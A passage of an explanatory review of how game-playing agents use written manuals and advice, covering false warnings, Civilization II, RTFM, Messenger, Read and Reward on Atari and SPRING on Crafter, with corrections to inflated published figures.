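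Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this pattern the hot stove effect. People show it too, although the effect can be small. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, ran two experiments with about 300 people each. Everyone got a misleading first impression of two identical bags of coloured balls and then drew from them 84 times. In the first experiment, draws could only win points, and the false impression faded. In the second, draws could only lose points. When losses were common, people tried both bags more evenly and corrected the mistake. When losses were rare, they still believed at the end that the bags differed, by 7 percentage points on average. Someone who avoids an imagined danger and usually comes to no harm may well conclude that avoiding it works.

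The asymmetry concerns how long a false belief lasts, not how much damage it does. Losing a life in a game teaches the player a lesson with little harm. An agent at a swimming pool that wrongly reads that acid and chlorine are safe together will learn the truth only by producing poisonous gas. Tessler and colleagues also point out that their players could always write a message after dying. If a mistake kills the learner for good, the correction may never reach anyone else.

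In a chain of players, a false warning can outlast the person who wrote it, because readers who obey it find no reason to delete it. The agent in *Language and Experience* writes a new message each time, but the message describes only the agent's best rulebook and does not mark which rules the agent has tested and which it has only read. An untested warning would therefore reach the next generation as fact. Some of Tessler's players admitted gaps in their knowledge, with lines such as "I didn't try using it", but such statements had no clear effect on the next player's performance.

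### What a teacher leaves out

Advice can also narrow a learner's exploration, even when it is all true. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 preschool children a toy with four hidden functions. An adult told some children that she would show them how the toy worked, then pulled a tube that squeaked. Others saw her produce the same squeak, but she either broke off to do something else or seemed to find it by accident. A fourth group saw no demonstration.

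| What the children saw | Different actions tried | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate lesson | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| A lesson that broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An apparent accident | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 6.15 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues argue that the children reasoned well. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show everything it does, so if she shows only the squeak, it probably does nothing else. The children can't infer this from an adult who is interrupted or doesn't know the toy. In a second experiment, children explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after overhearing the same lesson given to an adult, presumably because an adult might need to learn different things.

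In the invented example, a message that doesn't mention green lowers the probability of danger from 0.25 to 0.12 in the same way. This is reasonable only if writers usually mention dangers. The agent in *Language and Experience* strongly assumes that they do, because its language model is instructed to list every interaction that kills or transforms something. But people playing *plaqueAttack* often failed to mention important discoveries, and the agent had trouble learning from their messages. The agent's own messages could also mislead by omission, because the game has two good strategies and a message that described one tended to steer later generations away from the other.

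A demonstration seems to narrow exploration more than instruction in general does. *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (Zsoldos and Király, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 148 children. Those who watched an adult demonstrate a function and heard that this was how to play with the toy went on to try an average of 4.44 kinds of action. Those who found the function themselves and then heard the same sentence tried an average of 5.75, not significantly fewer than children who played without any help tried. Differences in how many functions the children found were less clear. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest letting learners explore before teaching them, especially when the teacher knows only part of the subject.

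### Judging the adviser

*Language and Experience* concludes that agents like its own need a way to judge how reliable advice is and adjust their exploration to match. Its formula assumes that the writer of the advice believes the true rules, so it doesn't account for writers who are mistaken.

In the invented example, such a judgement could change the player's decision. Suppose half of all writers never touched green and are guessing, so they warn against it 40% of the time whether or not it is deadly. The probability of reading a warning is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55 if green is deadly, and 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.225 if it is harmless. After reading a warning, the player's belief that green is deadly is now 0.45 instead of 0.82. That is low enough to make touching green worthwhile, and the player would then find out if the warning was false.

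Some agents estimate how reliable their advisers are as they go. In *BaRe-Mem* (2026), an agent starts by giving each adviser a one-half probability of being right, then raises or lowers it as it checks the adviser's answers. In *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025), the agent updates its beliefs about what kind of adviser it has and can decide when another suggestion is worth requesting.

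An agent that obeys a warning, however, doesn't find out whether it was true. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly concludes that people need feedback about the truth to judge how reliable a language model's advice is. An agent can get some of this feedback by testing the adviser's safer claims first. If the message also contains the line "touch yellow to finish the level", and touching yellow does nothing, the player has a reason to doubt the warning about green without risking a life.

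Language models often fail to discount poor advice even when they have reason to. In one test in *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), 42 versions of language models reached their target on small maps in 79% of attempts with helpful directions and in 4% with misleading ones. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions and a prediction from a source described as right 25% of the time, which is no better than chance with four options. Both models shifted towards the predicted answer, even when the stated accuracy was 0%. Models may also follow advice that they can recognise as bad. In *Under the Influence* (2026), malicious advice swayed the agents' decisions, although the same models, on average, rated the recommended actions as harmful.

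## Civilization II: a search program that read the manual

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) gave a program the official manual of the strategy game Civilization II. The agent in *Language and Experience* could use written advice because its language model already understood English, but this earlier program had to work out what the manual's words referred to while it played. The work, first published in an earlier version in 2011, appears to be the first full demonstration that a program can play a complex game better by reading about it.

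### The game and its manual

In Civilization II, each player starts with two settlers, two workers and an explorer, and founds cities, develops technologies and raises armies. A player wins by conquering the world or by sending a spaceship to another world. The researchers used Freeciv, an open-source remake that their program could control directly. Their program played on the smallest map Freeciv allows, which has 1,000 squares instead of the usual 4,000, against a single opponent, the game's built-in computer player.

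Even this small version is far too large to search completely. A player has about 18 units on average, each with about 15 possible actions, which makes 15¹⁸ or roughly 10²¹ combinations per turn. The program therefore chooses each unit's action separately, so it can't deliberately coordinate an attack.

The manual has 2,083 sentences that average 17 words. It covers the rules, the screen menus and basic strategy, such as where to found a city. It doesn't contain a complete plan for winning, and most of its sentences are irrelevant at any given moment.

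### Monte-Carlo search

Monte-Carlo search chooses a move by trying out many continuations in copies of the game. Before each real turn, the program copies the current position into a simulator and plays 20 turns ahead against the same computer opponent. It records its own score divided by the opponent's, then returns to the starting position and tries again. After 500 of these simulated runs, called roll-outs, it makes the move with the best average result:

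chosen action = the a with the largest (1/Nₐ) × [sum of the final scores of the Nₐ roll-outs that began with a]

If the program moved at random during roll-outs, it would waste most of them on hopeless play. It therefore also learns an action value Q(s, a), an estimate of the score that action a will lead to in state s. In roll-outs, it usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one, in case the estimates are wrong. The simplest version of the program calculates the estimate as a weighted sum:

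Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a)

Here f is a list of features, such as "the unit is on plains and the action is to irrigate", and w holds a weight for each feature. The program learns new weights for every real turn, because the researchers found no benefit in carrying the old ones over.

A game of 100 turns therefore takes 50,000 roll-outs, or a million simulated turns. This took about three hours on a desktop computer, which was possible only because the researchers had sped up Freeciv's code by several orders of magnitude.

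### One sentence on its way through the network

The version that reads the manual replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Branavan and colleagues explain it with the sentence "Use settlers to irrigate land near your city". Suppose a settler is on plains near a city, and the program must decide whether to irrigate the land or build another city.

For each possible action, the network first picks the sentence that seems most relevant. It gives each sentence y in the manual d a probability:

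p(y | s, a, d) ∝ exp(u · φ(y, s, a, d))

The features φ pair words in the sentence with facts about the state and the action, and u holds their weights. When the action being scored is irrigation, the word "irrigate" can make this sentence more probable. All weights start at zero, so every sentence is equally likely at first.

The network then labels each word in the chosen sentence as describing an action or a state, or as background. It bases each label on the word itself, its part of speech and its grammatical links to other words, which come from a ready-made parser. In the example, "settlers" and "irrigate" are action words, while "land", "near" and "city" are state words.

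Finally, the network estimates the value of the action from the game and the labelled sentence together:

Q(s, a) = w · f(s, a, y, z)

Here z stands for the labels. One feature is active when the action is to irrigate and "irrigate" is labeled an action word. Another is active when the unit is near a city and "city" is labeled a state word. If the program evaluates building a city using the same sentence, a different feature pairs that action with the word "irrigate", so the network can learn that the sentence supports irrigating but not building a city.

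When a roll-out ends with score R, the program adjusts every weight θ in the network:

change in θ = α × [R − Q(s, a)] × ∂Q/∂θ

The learning rate α is 0.0001. If, for example, the network predicts a score ratio of 1.1 for irrigating and the roll-out ends at 1.4, the weight of each active yes-or-no feature in the last step rises by 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.00003. This change is tiny, but the program learns from about 180,000 simulated decisions before each real turn. The same error also changes u and v, the weights used to choose the sentence and label its words. If irrigating goes better than predicted, the network generally becomes more likely to choose this sentence and label it the same way again.

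Nobody tells the program which sentences matter or what their words refer to. Its only feedback is the simulated scores. It resets its weights every turn, so it has to relearn how to read the manual each time.

### How much the manual helped

The main test counted wins within 100 turns because full games could last for days. Each row of the table covers 200 games, and most of the games with neither a win nor a loss were still going after 100 turns.

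| Player | Text supplied | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of game features | None | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Text-free network | None | 26.1% | 3.7% |
| Reading network | Scrambled manual | 40.3% | 4.3% |
| Reading network | Real manual | 53.7% | 5.9% |

Winning this quickly is hard. When the built-in computer player faced a copy of itself, neither side ever won within 100 turns.

With the real manual, the reading network scored 27.6 points higher than the text-free network (53.7 − 26.1). The scrambled manual, with the same words in random order, produced 14.2 of those points, so only the remaining 13.4, about half the gain, can be credited to the text's meaning. A rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a 95% interval of 4 to 23 points for this remainder.

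Random text can help because each sentence gives the network another internal unit to adjust. A meaningless sentence that happens to contain "irrigate" can still become a marker for certain situations. The scrambled manual may also have kept a little real information, since its words could still match names in the game. In that case, 13.4 points would slightly understate the value of the text.

When the researchers presented the work in 2011, some audience members objected that better learning systems without text would have narrowed the gap. Eugene Charniak, a computer scientist at Brown University, replied in MIT News' *Computer learns language by playing games* that the important point was that the program had extracted useful information from the manual. The scrambled-text control supports both views, since much of the improvement came from a more flexible network but the real manual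 still added something.

In full games, the reading network won 65.4% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the text-free network and 24.8% for the weighted sum. Each figure comes from 100 games. The researchers didn't report full games with a scrambled manual, so it isn't clear how much of the 33.9-point gain over the text-free network came from the meaning of the text.

The manual didn't visibly reduce early defeats. The reading network lost slightly more games within 100 turns than the text-free one, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. All versions learned the same basic strategy of building an army quickly and capturing the opponent's cities, and the manual helped the program do this better.

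### What the program understood

Branavan and colleagues gave the program random selections of sentences from the manual. Its win rate rose roughly in a straight line with the amount of text, as expected if the program was using the manual's content. With the scrambled manual, its win rate matched the value on this line for no useful text.

The researchers also removed parts of the program's reading ability:

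| Version of the reading network | Wins within 100 turns |
|---|---|
| Complete | 53.7% |
| No matching of the manual's words to the game's own labels | 49.0% |
| Picks a sentence but doesn't label its words | 46.7% |
| Labels words at random | 44% |
| Labels words without any grammatical links | 39.6% |
| Labels words without knowing which word each one depends on | 33.0% |

The label matching gave the program a head start. Freeciv has 256 text labels, such as the names of units and terrain, and 135 of them also occur in the manual, where they make up only 3.2% of the running text. The program still won 49.0% of its games without the matching, so it must have learned many of the connections between words and game features from the scores.

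The evidence that grammar helps is weaker. Labelling words added only 7 points, and Branavan and colleagues noted in their 2011 paper that this gain was not statistically significant. The versions in the last two rows scored lower than the one that doesn't label words, so labelling words badly may be worse than not labelling them. Oddly, removing one kind of grammatical information hurt performance more than removing all of it, but that difference could easily be chance.

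To test whether the program picked sensible sentences, the researchers mixed the manual with an equal number of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The program chose sentences from the manual 71.8% of the time overall and 94.2% of the time in the first 25 turns, where guessing would give about 50%. The rate fell later in the game, apparently because the manual is written for beginners and has little advice about that stage. When the researchers took the manual away after turn 50, the program still won 53.3% of its games, almost exactly the same share as when it kept the manual.

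The program interpreted individual words less accurately. It distinguished action words from state words with 78.9% accuracy, but this fell to 45.1% when it also had to recognise background words, where guessing would give 33.3%. It linked "grassland" with settlers building cities, as the manual recommends, but it also linked "build" with pheasants, which are a food resource on the map. These links are correlations that helped predict the score, so some of them are accidental.

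The program relied on the parser, the game's labels, and feature templates that people had designed for this game. The templates produced about 473,200 features. MIT News therefore understated what the system was given when it wrote that the system began with "virtually no prior knowledge" of the task or the language.

### Why the 79% figure was wrong

Many descriptions of this work give a higher win rate. The 2011 paper reported that the program won 78.8% of full games with the manual, compared with 62.2% for the text-free network and 45.7% for the weighted sum. MIT News reported a jump from 46% to 79%.

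A bug in Freeciv had inflated all three figures. The game sometimes crashed partway through, and the researchers at first assumed the crashes were random. They later found that crashes were more common in games the program was losing. They fixed the bug and ran new games, which gave 65.4%, 31.5% and 24.8%. The results for the first 100 turns stayed the same.

Presumably the crashed games were not counted. Suppose one player would win 65 of 100 games and another would win 30, but crashes remove 60% of each player's losses. The first player is left with 65 wins and 14 losses, an apparent win rate of 82%. The second has 30 wins and 28 losses, or 52%. The bug inflates the weaker player's win rate more because that player has more losses to remove.

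The real correction followed this pattern, lowering every win rate but doubling the reading network's lead over the text-free network from 16.6 to 33.9 percentage points. The old win rate is still repeated, partly because the abstract of a companion paper, *Non-Linear Monte-Carlo Search in Civilization II*, also gives a figure of over 78%.

### Simulation as a check on misreading

Misreading the manual did little harm because the program tried out its interpretations in simulated roll-outs before moving the settler in the real game. If it wrongly connected the manual's advice about rivers with deserts, for example, it would found a city in the desert during some roll-outs, get low scores, and reduce the weights that led it there.

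The Civilization program runs its roll-outs in the actual game code, which also protects it against the false warnings that misled readers in *Language and Experience*. If it tries something the manual seems to advise against, the roll-out shows what would happen. The agent in the earlier study planned with its own beliefs about the rules. Language models can now turn written rules into a simulator, but a misreading of the rules would become part of that simulator.

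*Grounding Linguistic Analysis in Control Applications* (Branavan, 2012) measured the value of this kind of checking in a follow-up experiment. A program read a wiki about Minecraft, a game in which players collect materials and make things from them, and looked for statements that one thing is needed to get another, such as seeds for wheat. It started with 694 candidate pairs, but human readers judged that the text supported only 94 of them. The program used the candidates to plan 98 tasks, such as cooking or making furniture, and learned which pairs to trust from whether its planning succeeded. If the planner could get wheat without first getting seeds, for example, seeds were probably not required.

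| Information used for planning | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No text | 69.4% |
| All 694 candidate pairs | 75.5% |
| Pairs filtered by planning results | 80.2% |
| Pairs that human readers found in the text | 84.7% |

Unfiltered readings helped, and filtering them added almost 5 points more. The program solved 31% of the harder tasks without text, 48% with all the candidate readings and 59% after filtering.

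Simulation can only correct mistakes that affect the score before the roll-out ends. A badly placed city that causes trouble after 30 turns may look fine in a 20-turn roll-out. The Civilization experiments also had an unusually good simulator, with the same rules and opponent as the real game. Branavan and colleagues limit the method to tasks that have a built-in measure of success and that a computer can simulate. There is rarely a copy of a hospital or a company's payment system in which an agent can try 500 versions of its next action.

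An agent working on a live system needs other signs that it has misread something. In another part of his thesis, Branavan trained a program to follow Windows help pages by having it carry out the instructions. If the next sentence mentioned nothing visible on the screen, the program treated this as evidence that an earlier step had been wrong. According to Branavan's presentation of the results, it carried out 79% of the commands correctly, as many as a version trained on human annotations. The check takes little computation, but it detects a mistake only after the agent has made it.

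The Civilization experiments didn't measure harm or test a manual with false statements. Their method would be a poor way to learn prohibitions. If a manual forbids something that the game allows, and doing it raises the score, the program will learn to treat the rule as bad advice.

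## Invented grid worlds and Atari: connecting a manual's words to objects

The Civilization program learned to read one manual for one game. Later researchers wanted an agent that could learn to read once and then use the manual of a game it had never played. Such an agent has to ground the manual's words in what it sees, because it can't use advice about a ghost until it knows which object on the screen is the ghost.

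Researchers first studied how agents connect a manual's words to objects in two invented grid worlds, RTFM and Messenger, where the rules and the manual change from game to game. *Read and Reap the Rewards* then tested the use of real manuals for Atari games.

### One game of RTFM

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduced a game called Read to Fight Monsters. Before each episode, the software randomly assigns monsters to teams and sets which weapons defeat which kinds of monster. It then generates a document listing these facts in random order. Memorising the rules of earlier episodes doesn't help, because they change each time.

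In one episode, the agent's goal is "Defeat the Order of the Forest". The grid holds a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. According to the document, goblins, jaguars and lynxes belong to the Order of the Forest, fanatical and shimmering weapons defeat fire monsters, and arcane and blessed weapons defeat poison monsters. The document also covers monsters that aren't in this episode.

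The agent must combine these facts to work out that the goblin is its target and that it needs the sword. It can carry only one item, and the monsters move towards it 60% of the time. A trained agent picked up the sword in the fifth frame, dodged the bat while chasing the goblin, and won in the eleventh.

An agent loses the game if it fights the wrong monster or uses the wrong weapon on the right one, so its win rate also shows how often it avoids a fatal mistake.

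### How the text and the grid adjust each other

The agent's neural network, txt2π, turns the text and the grid into lists of numbers called features. In each of its five main layers, the text changes the grid's features and the grid changes the text's:

new grid features = max(0, (1 + γ) × grid features + β)

new text features = max(0, (1 + Γ) × text features + B)

The network calculates γ and β from the text, and Γ and B from the grid. Suppose one feature of the goblin's square has the value 0.5 and β is 0. A γ of 1 doubles the feature to 1, while a γ of −1 reduces it to 0, so it has no further effect. The layer adds the two results, and the next layer uses a summary of them to determine which parts of the document get the most weight.

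This lets the network follow a chain of facts. In the goblin game, the goal can direct it to the line about the Order of the Forest, which strengthens the signal from the goblin's square. The words "fire goblin" in that square can then direct a later layer to the line about weapons that defeat fire. The trained network's attention fits this account. Its goal-based attention consistently fell on the clause about the target team, and its later layers focused on text near the monsters and weapon types, particularly those in the current game.

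When Zhong and colleagues removed either the grid's effect on how the agent processed the text or one of its two ways of searching the document, the agent won only about half its games. It often attacked the right monster with a random weapon, so it had apparently learned to use the line about teams but not the one about weapons.

### What RTFM agents learned, and at what cost

The full game was too hard to learn from scratch, so the researchers started with stationary monsters, one monster per team and simple fixed wording, then added the complications one at a time. The first stage took 100 million frames and the next three took 50 million each, for a total of 250 million. *Read and Reap the Rewards* later described this model as needing 200 million training samples, but the RTFM paper gives 200 million as the number of possible games.

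Each win rate below is an average of five training runs, tested on rules that the agent had not met in training.

| Version of RTFM | Grid used in training | Wins on a 6×6 grid | Wins on a 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6×6 | 83% | 66% |
| Full | 6×6 | 55% | 55% |
| Full | 10×10 | Not reported | 43% |

In the simplest version, the agent won almost as often with new rules as with those it had trained on (84%), which is strong evidence that it was reading. Its win rate was 17 points lower on a larger grid, although the rules worked in the same way. In the full game, which people can solve consistently, moving to a larger grid made no difference, but agents trained on the larger grid won less often. The runs varied so much, with standard deviations of 13 to 27 points, that the differences within the full game could easily be due to chance.

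*Reading to Learn* (Zhong, 2023) describes the aim of this work as handling new problems from a written description, without experience or labelled examples. RTFM partly achieves this, since a trained agent needs no practice with a new set of rules. But the agent lost many games before it learned to read, so the method suits tasks where it can train in a copy of the environment in which failure does no harm.

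RTFM also makes grounding easy. Each square contains words such as "fire goblin", and the document uses the same words, so the agent never has to discover what "goblin" refers to.

### Messenger: symbols without names

*Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan, 2021) removed this help. In its game, Messenger, the agent must collect a message from one object and take it to another while avoiding an enemy. The agent sees only arbitrary symbols and is not told which one represents, for example, the mage described in the manual.

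Paid writers produced 5,316 descriptions, with varied wording and some typing errors. One manual has the line "the mugger rushing away is the opposition posing a serious threat" and another line describing an approaching "crook" who has the message. Both words refer to the same kind of object, a thief, so the agent must watch how the two thieves move to tell which one is dangerous.

An agent could learn some of the words by counting which symbols they appear with. If the word "plane" is in the manual whenever a certain symbol is on the grid, and not otherwise, the word probably names that symbol. To limit this shortcut, the researchers made some objects, such as the mage, the sword and the orb, appear in training only as a group. All three words then occur equally often with all three symbols, so the agent can match them only by touching objects and checking the results against the text.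 If it receives the message when it touches a symbol, and the mage has the message according to the manual, it can infer that the symbol is the mage.

In the version with three moving objects, a program that relied on counting won 85% of training games with the mixed objects but only 22% of those with fixed groups. The researchers' model, EMMA, won about 95% of both kinds.

### How EMMA matches an object to a sentence

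EMMA (Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention) gives each symbol a query, which is a list of 256 numbers. It also gives each description a key, for matching it to a symbol, and a value, which carries what the description contains about the object. For a symbol with query q and descriptions with keys k₁, k₂ and so on, the weight of description i is

weightᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √256) / [sum of exp(q · kⱼ / √256) over all descriptions j]

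The product q · k is large when the query and the key match well. Suppose the mage symbol scores 48 with the mage's description, 16 with the sword's and 0 with the orb's. Dividing by √256 = 16 gives 3, 1 and 0, and the formula then assigns about 84% of the weight to the mage's description.

EMMA then replaces the symbol on the grid with the weighted average of the values. The part of the network that chooses moves therefore receives something like "enemy" where the mage stands, and has to learn only once how to avoid enemies. EMMA starts with a pretrained language model, BERT, and uses the game's rewards, without labeled matches, to learn which description belongs to which symbol.

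Training on a single graphics card took up to 12, 48 and 72 hours for the game's three stages. The test games assigned the roles of message holder and goal to objects only in combinations that never occurred in training.

| Stage | EMMA | Same model, told which description fits which object | Expert human player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three stationary objects | 85% | 97% | 98% |
| 2. Three objects that can move | 85% | 87% | 98% |
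| 3. Five objects, some identical except in how they move | 10% | 80% | 84% |

The human figures don't measure grounding, because the expert saw the first two letters of each object's name. The middle column is more useful for explaining the failure in stage 3. EMMA could find the descriptions of mages but couldn't distinguish the fleeing mage from the chasing one. A model given the correct matches did well.

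Success in training is also poor evidence that an agent is reading the manual. A version of txt2π, the RTFM model, won 98% of its stage 1 training games but only 2.5% of the test games, below the 7.8% won by random play. It had apparently memorised which objects were safe in training, and those objects had different roles in the test games.

Hanjie and colleagues also altered the manuals in stage 2. EMMA's win rate fell only to 78% when they added a description of an absent object and to 75% when they used unfamiliar synonyms, but it fell to 33% when they deleted one of the three descriptions. EMMA could still have worked out the missing role by elimination, because if one object has the message and another is the goal, the third must be the enemy. It had learned to look up each object's role but, in most cases, not to deduce one that the manual left out.

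### From an Atari manual to +5 or −5

RTFM's documents came from templates, and Messenger's manuals had one short description per object. *Read and Reap the Rewards* used the official manuals of four Atari games, which are two or three pages long and include trademark notices and jokes. Its method, Read and Reward, uses ready-made language models to turn the manual into extra rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, instead of training the agent to read.

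The method first picks the ten most important objects in the manual, using a standard measure of how characteristic a word is of a text. A question-answering model then extracts passages on the aim of the game and on what happens when the player hits each object. A second language model receives these passages and a question such as "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" If the model rates "yes" above "no", the learner gets a reward of +5 each time it touches that object. Otherwise, it gets −5 for each touch.

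This can draw out advice that the manual only implies. The Skiing manual explains that hitting an obstacle loses the player time and that the aim is to finish quickly, but it doesn't state that hitting a tree lowers the final reward. The second model has to infer that from the two facts.

For Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, the researchers made the games harder to learn by withholding the score until the end. They tested three standard learners, A2C, PPO and R2D1, with three runs of each. The table gives the average score without the manual, then with it.

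| Game | A2C | PPO | R2D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −23 → −5.2 | −23 → −8.1 | −23 → −2.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 387 → 455 | 200 → 284 | 1,999 → 3,001 |
| Breakout | 2.1 → −4.5 | 1.9 → 10.2 | 2.1 → 10 |

Most of these gains are large. The agents still lost at Tennis, but by much less. A2C's 68-point gain in Ms. Pac-Man is the least certain, because it is about the same size as the spread between runs.

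The table's Breakout score of −4.5 for A2C with the manual is almost certainly a mistake. It would mean that the manual hurt A2C, but the table's caption reports improvement throughout, and another table in the paper gives 14 for the same combination. Breakout awards points for hitting bricks, so a negative score makes little sense. The training curves also show the agent that reads the manual ahead in all three games. The score of 14 is more believable, but the exact gain for A2C in Breakout is too uncertain to quote.

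Very little of the manual seems necessary for the gains. A few lines from Wikipedia led to much the same yes-or-no answers as the two-page official text, and to similar scores. Before the learner starts playing, the manual is reduced to at most ten such answers, which a person who knew the game could have typed in. The comparison also lacks a control equivalent to scrambled text, such as a learner that gets +5 and −5 for randomly chosen objects. This control would show how much of the gain came from correct advice and how much from more frequent rewards, which may encourage an agent to move around and touch things.

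### The speed-ups and the headlines

*Read and Reap the Rewards* also tested Agent57, a much stronger learner that had beaten the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games. The researchers trained it for a million steps without the manual and then measured how soon a version with the manual reached the same score.

| Game | Steps needed with the manual | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 600,000 | 1.67 times |
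| Ms. Pac-Man | 510,000 | 2 times |
| Breakout | 8,911 | 112 times |

The paper puts these results in a section on games with normal, immediate rewards, but the table's caption refers to delayed rewards. The difference affects how to interpret the 112-fold speed-up in Breakout. With delayed rewards, the other learners scored only about 2 without the manual, so if Agent57 did no better, the speed-up means that it reached a very poor score quickly. With immediate rewards, the speed-up would be more impressive, but the manual would only have made learning faster, because the paper reports no improvement in scores under those conditions.

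The best-known claim is about Skiing, where a player must pass through gates and avoid trees. Agent57 needed 80 billion frames to learn it, or about 85 years of continuous play. Under the heading "AI learns to game 6,000 times faster", the technology news site The Decoder reported that reading the manual cut this to 13 million frames, or about five days.

The division is correct, but the two agents didn't learn to ski equally well. The one with the manual scored 60% better than random play, and the paper reports a 50% gap between it and Agent57. A fair speed-up would compare how long both agents took to reach the same score. The paper also gives two different figures for the saving in frames, 1,000-fold in its abstract and more than ten times in its results section, so the size of the speed-up remains unclear.

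A better comparison is with A2C, the same learner without the manual. Adding the manual improved A2C's score in Skiing, which is good evidence that the method works, though much less dramatic than the headline claim.

### When the detector misses a tree

Skiing was the only game in which the system found the objects by looking at the screen. In the other three, the researchers read object positions from the game's memory, after labelling about 15 frames by hand. The results for those games therefore show what a manual can add once researchers have solved much of the grounding problem for the system.

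For Skiing, one program drew boxes around objects, and another, CLIP, matched each box to a word from the manual. The system counted a hit when another object's box overlapped the skier's. In one frame, the first program put the skier and a tree in a single box, which CLIP labelled "tree". Because the skier had no separate box, the system didn't count a hit, and the learner didn't get its −5 penalty. In another frame, the first program missed a flag right beside the skier, so the learner didn't get its +5 reward.

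Both errors happened when objects touched, which is when they are hardest to tell apart and when the reward depends on telling them apart. The researchers added a tracker that gives each object its most frequent label over time, which helps when labels flicker but not when an object goes undetected. Skiing has a white background and clearly distinct objects, so they regarded it as one of the easiest Atari games for this task.

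The learner can hit a tree without a penalty even when the language model has given the right answer about trees, so these failures don't come from misunderstanding the manual. Checking only the extracted answers would not reveal them.

### How "avoid ghosts" loses its condition

In Ms. Pac-Man, touching a ghost normally costs a life. After the player eats an energy pill, however, the ghosts turn blue for a while, and the player can eat them for extra points. The full rule has two parts:

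| Situation | What a suitable extra reward would be | What Read and Reward gives |
|---|---|---|
| Touching a ghost with no pill active | −5 | −5 |
| Touching a blue ghost after eating a pill | +5 | −5 |

An agent that eats a pill and then catches two blue ghosts should get +10, but it gets −10, the same as if it had run into two dangerous ghosts.

The missing condition was in the manual. The passages that the first model extracted include advice to "stay close to an energy pill before eating it, and tease the ghosts". But the only question in the next step is whether the player should hit a ghost, and the answer has to be yes or no, so it can't include the condition. "No" is the better answer, since a reward for touching every ghost would get the agent killed, but it is still wrong in some of the most valuable moments of the game.

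A better question wouldn't have been enough, because conditions need grounding as much as objects do. The system didn't detect energy pills, so it couldn't tell when the condition applied. It would also have needed to remember the pill after it disappeared from the screen, or to treat blue ghosts as a different object.

The mistake is also hard to unlearn. The Civilization program used the manual only to predict its score, so a bad reading lost influence when the predictions failed. Read and Reward adds its reading to the reward, which the learner tries to maximise whether or not the reading was right. The true score still counts, but in these experiments it arrived only at the end of the game, combined with the results of everything else the agent had done, while the penalty for a blue ghost arrives immediately. A learner that avoids all ghosts as a result will rarely find out what a blue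 one is worth, much like the players who obeyed a false warning about green blocks.

Avoiding ghosts is still a good rule on average, and the scores in Ms. Pac-Man rose. Losing a rule's condition could do more damage elsewhere. The invented pool's manual says, "After each dose of chlorine, keep the main pool's gate shut for four hours." If a system asks only "Should you open the gate?", either answer turns this correct instruction into a wrong rule. If the answer is no, the agent gets −5 each time it opens the gate, and its best plan may be never to open the pool. If the answer is yes, the agent gets +5 for letting people in straight after a dose.

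### Which limits newer models have removed

Manuals of this size are no longer too long for language models. Read and Reward had to split two or three pages into pieces because its language models couldn't process them whole. Current models can keep the full text in context while they play, so they don't need to reduce a rule to a number and can apply its conditions when they become relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro's near-perfect record in *DiG-bench* once it had the written rules suggests that this works well, but those games consist of text, so they don't test whether a model can find a ghost in a picture.

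Unfamiliar symbols also seem to be much less of a problem now than they were for EMMA. GPT-6 Astra's results on *ARC-AGI-3* show that, even without a manual, a model can work out what unnamed objects do.

Misleading appearances can still cause trouble, as the keys drawn as lava did in *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*. Even if a manual for such a game correctly told the agent to collect keys, the agent might avoid them because they look like lava.

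Better vision alone also wouldn't fix the reward for ghosts. With a perfect ghost detector, Read and Reward would apply its −5 more reliably, including when the ghosts were blue.

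## Language models that play from rulebooks, papers and memory

Read and Reward reduced each manual to a few yes-or-no answers. Later in 2023, some of the same researchers gave a game's text to GPT-4, a much stronger language model, and let it choose every move. Such a model has learned what most words mean, but it has also memorized many other texts, some of which are wrong for the game it is playing.

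### SPRING: playing Crafter from a research paper

*SPRING* (Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on Crafter, using the academic paper that introduced the game as the manual. Crafter is a simple relative of Minecraft with 17 possible actions, in which the player collects materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. Many of its 22 achievements depend on earlier ones. For example, a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone.

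Before play, the model reads the paper one paragraph at a time and discards paragraphs that don't help with the game. It then answers four questions about the rest, such as what each action requires, and merges the answers into a set of notes. During play, a separate program describes the screen in words. Before every move, GPT-4 answers nine questions:

1. What objects are nearby, and what does each provide and require?
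2. What was the last action?
3. Does the player meet the requirements for each object?
4. Did the last action succeed, and if not, why?
5. What are the three most important sub-tasks?
6. What does the top sub-task require, and what comes first?
7. What are the five best actions, and what does each require?
8. Does the player meet those requirements?
9. Which of the possible actions is best?

With each question, the model receives the notes, the last two screen descriptions, and only the earlier answers that the question depends on.

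| Player | Training steps | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Not applicable | 14.3 | 50.5% |
| SPRING with GPT-4 | 0 | 12.3 | 27.3% |
| DreamerV3, the best trained learner | 1 million | 11.7 | 14.5% |
| PPO, a standard learner | 1 million | 4.2 | 4.6% |
| Random play | 0 | 2.1 | 1.6% |

SPRING's lead over DreamerV3 is much larger in score than in reward. The reward is roughly the number of achievements in a game, and the 0.6-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The score depends on how often the player unlocks each achievement. If sᵢ is the success rate for achievement i in percent, then

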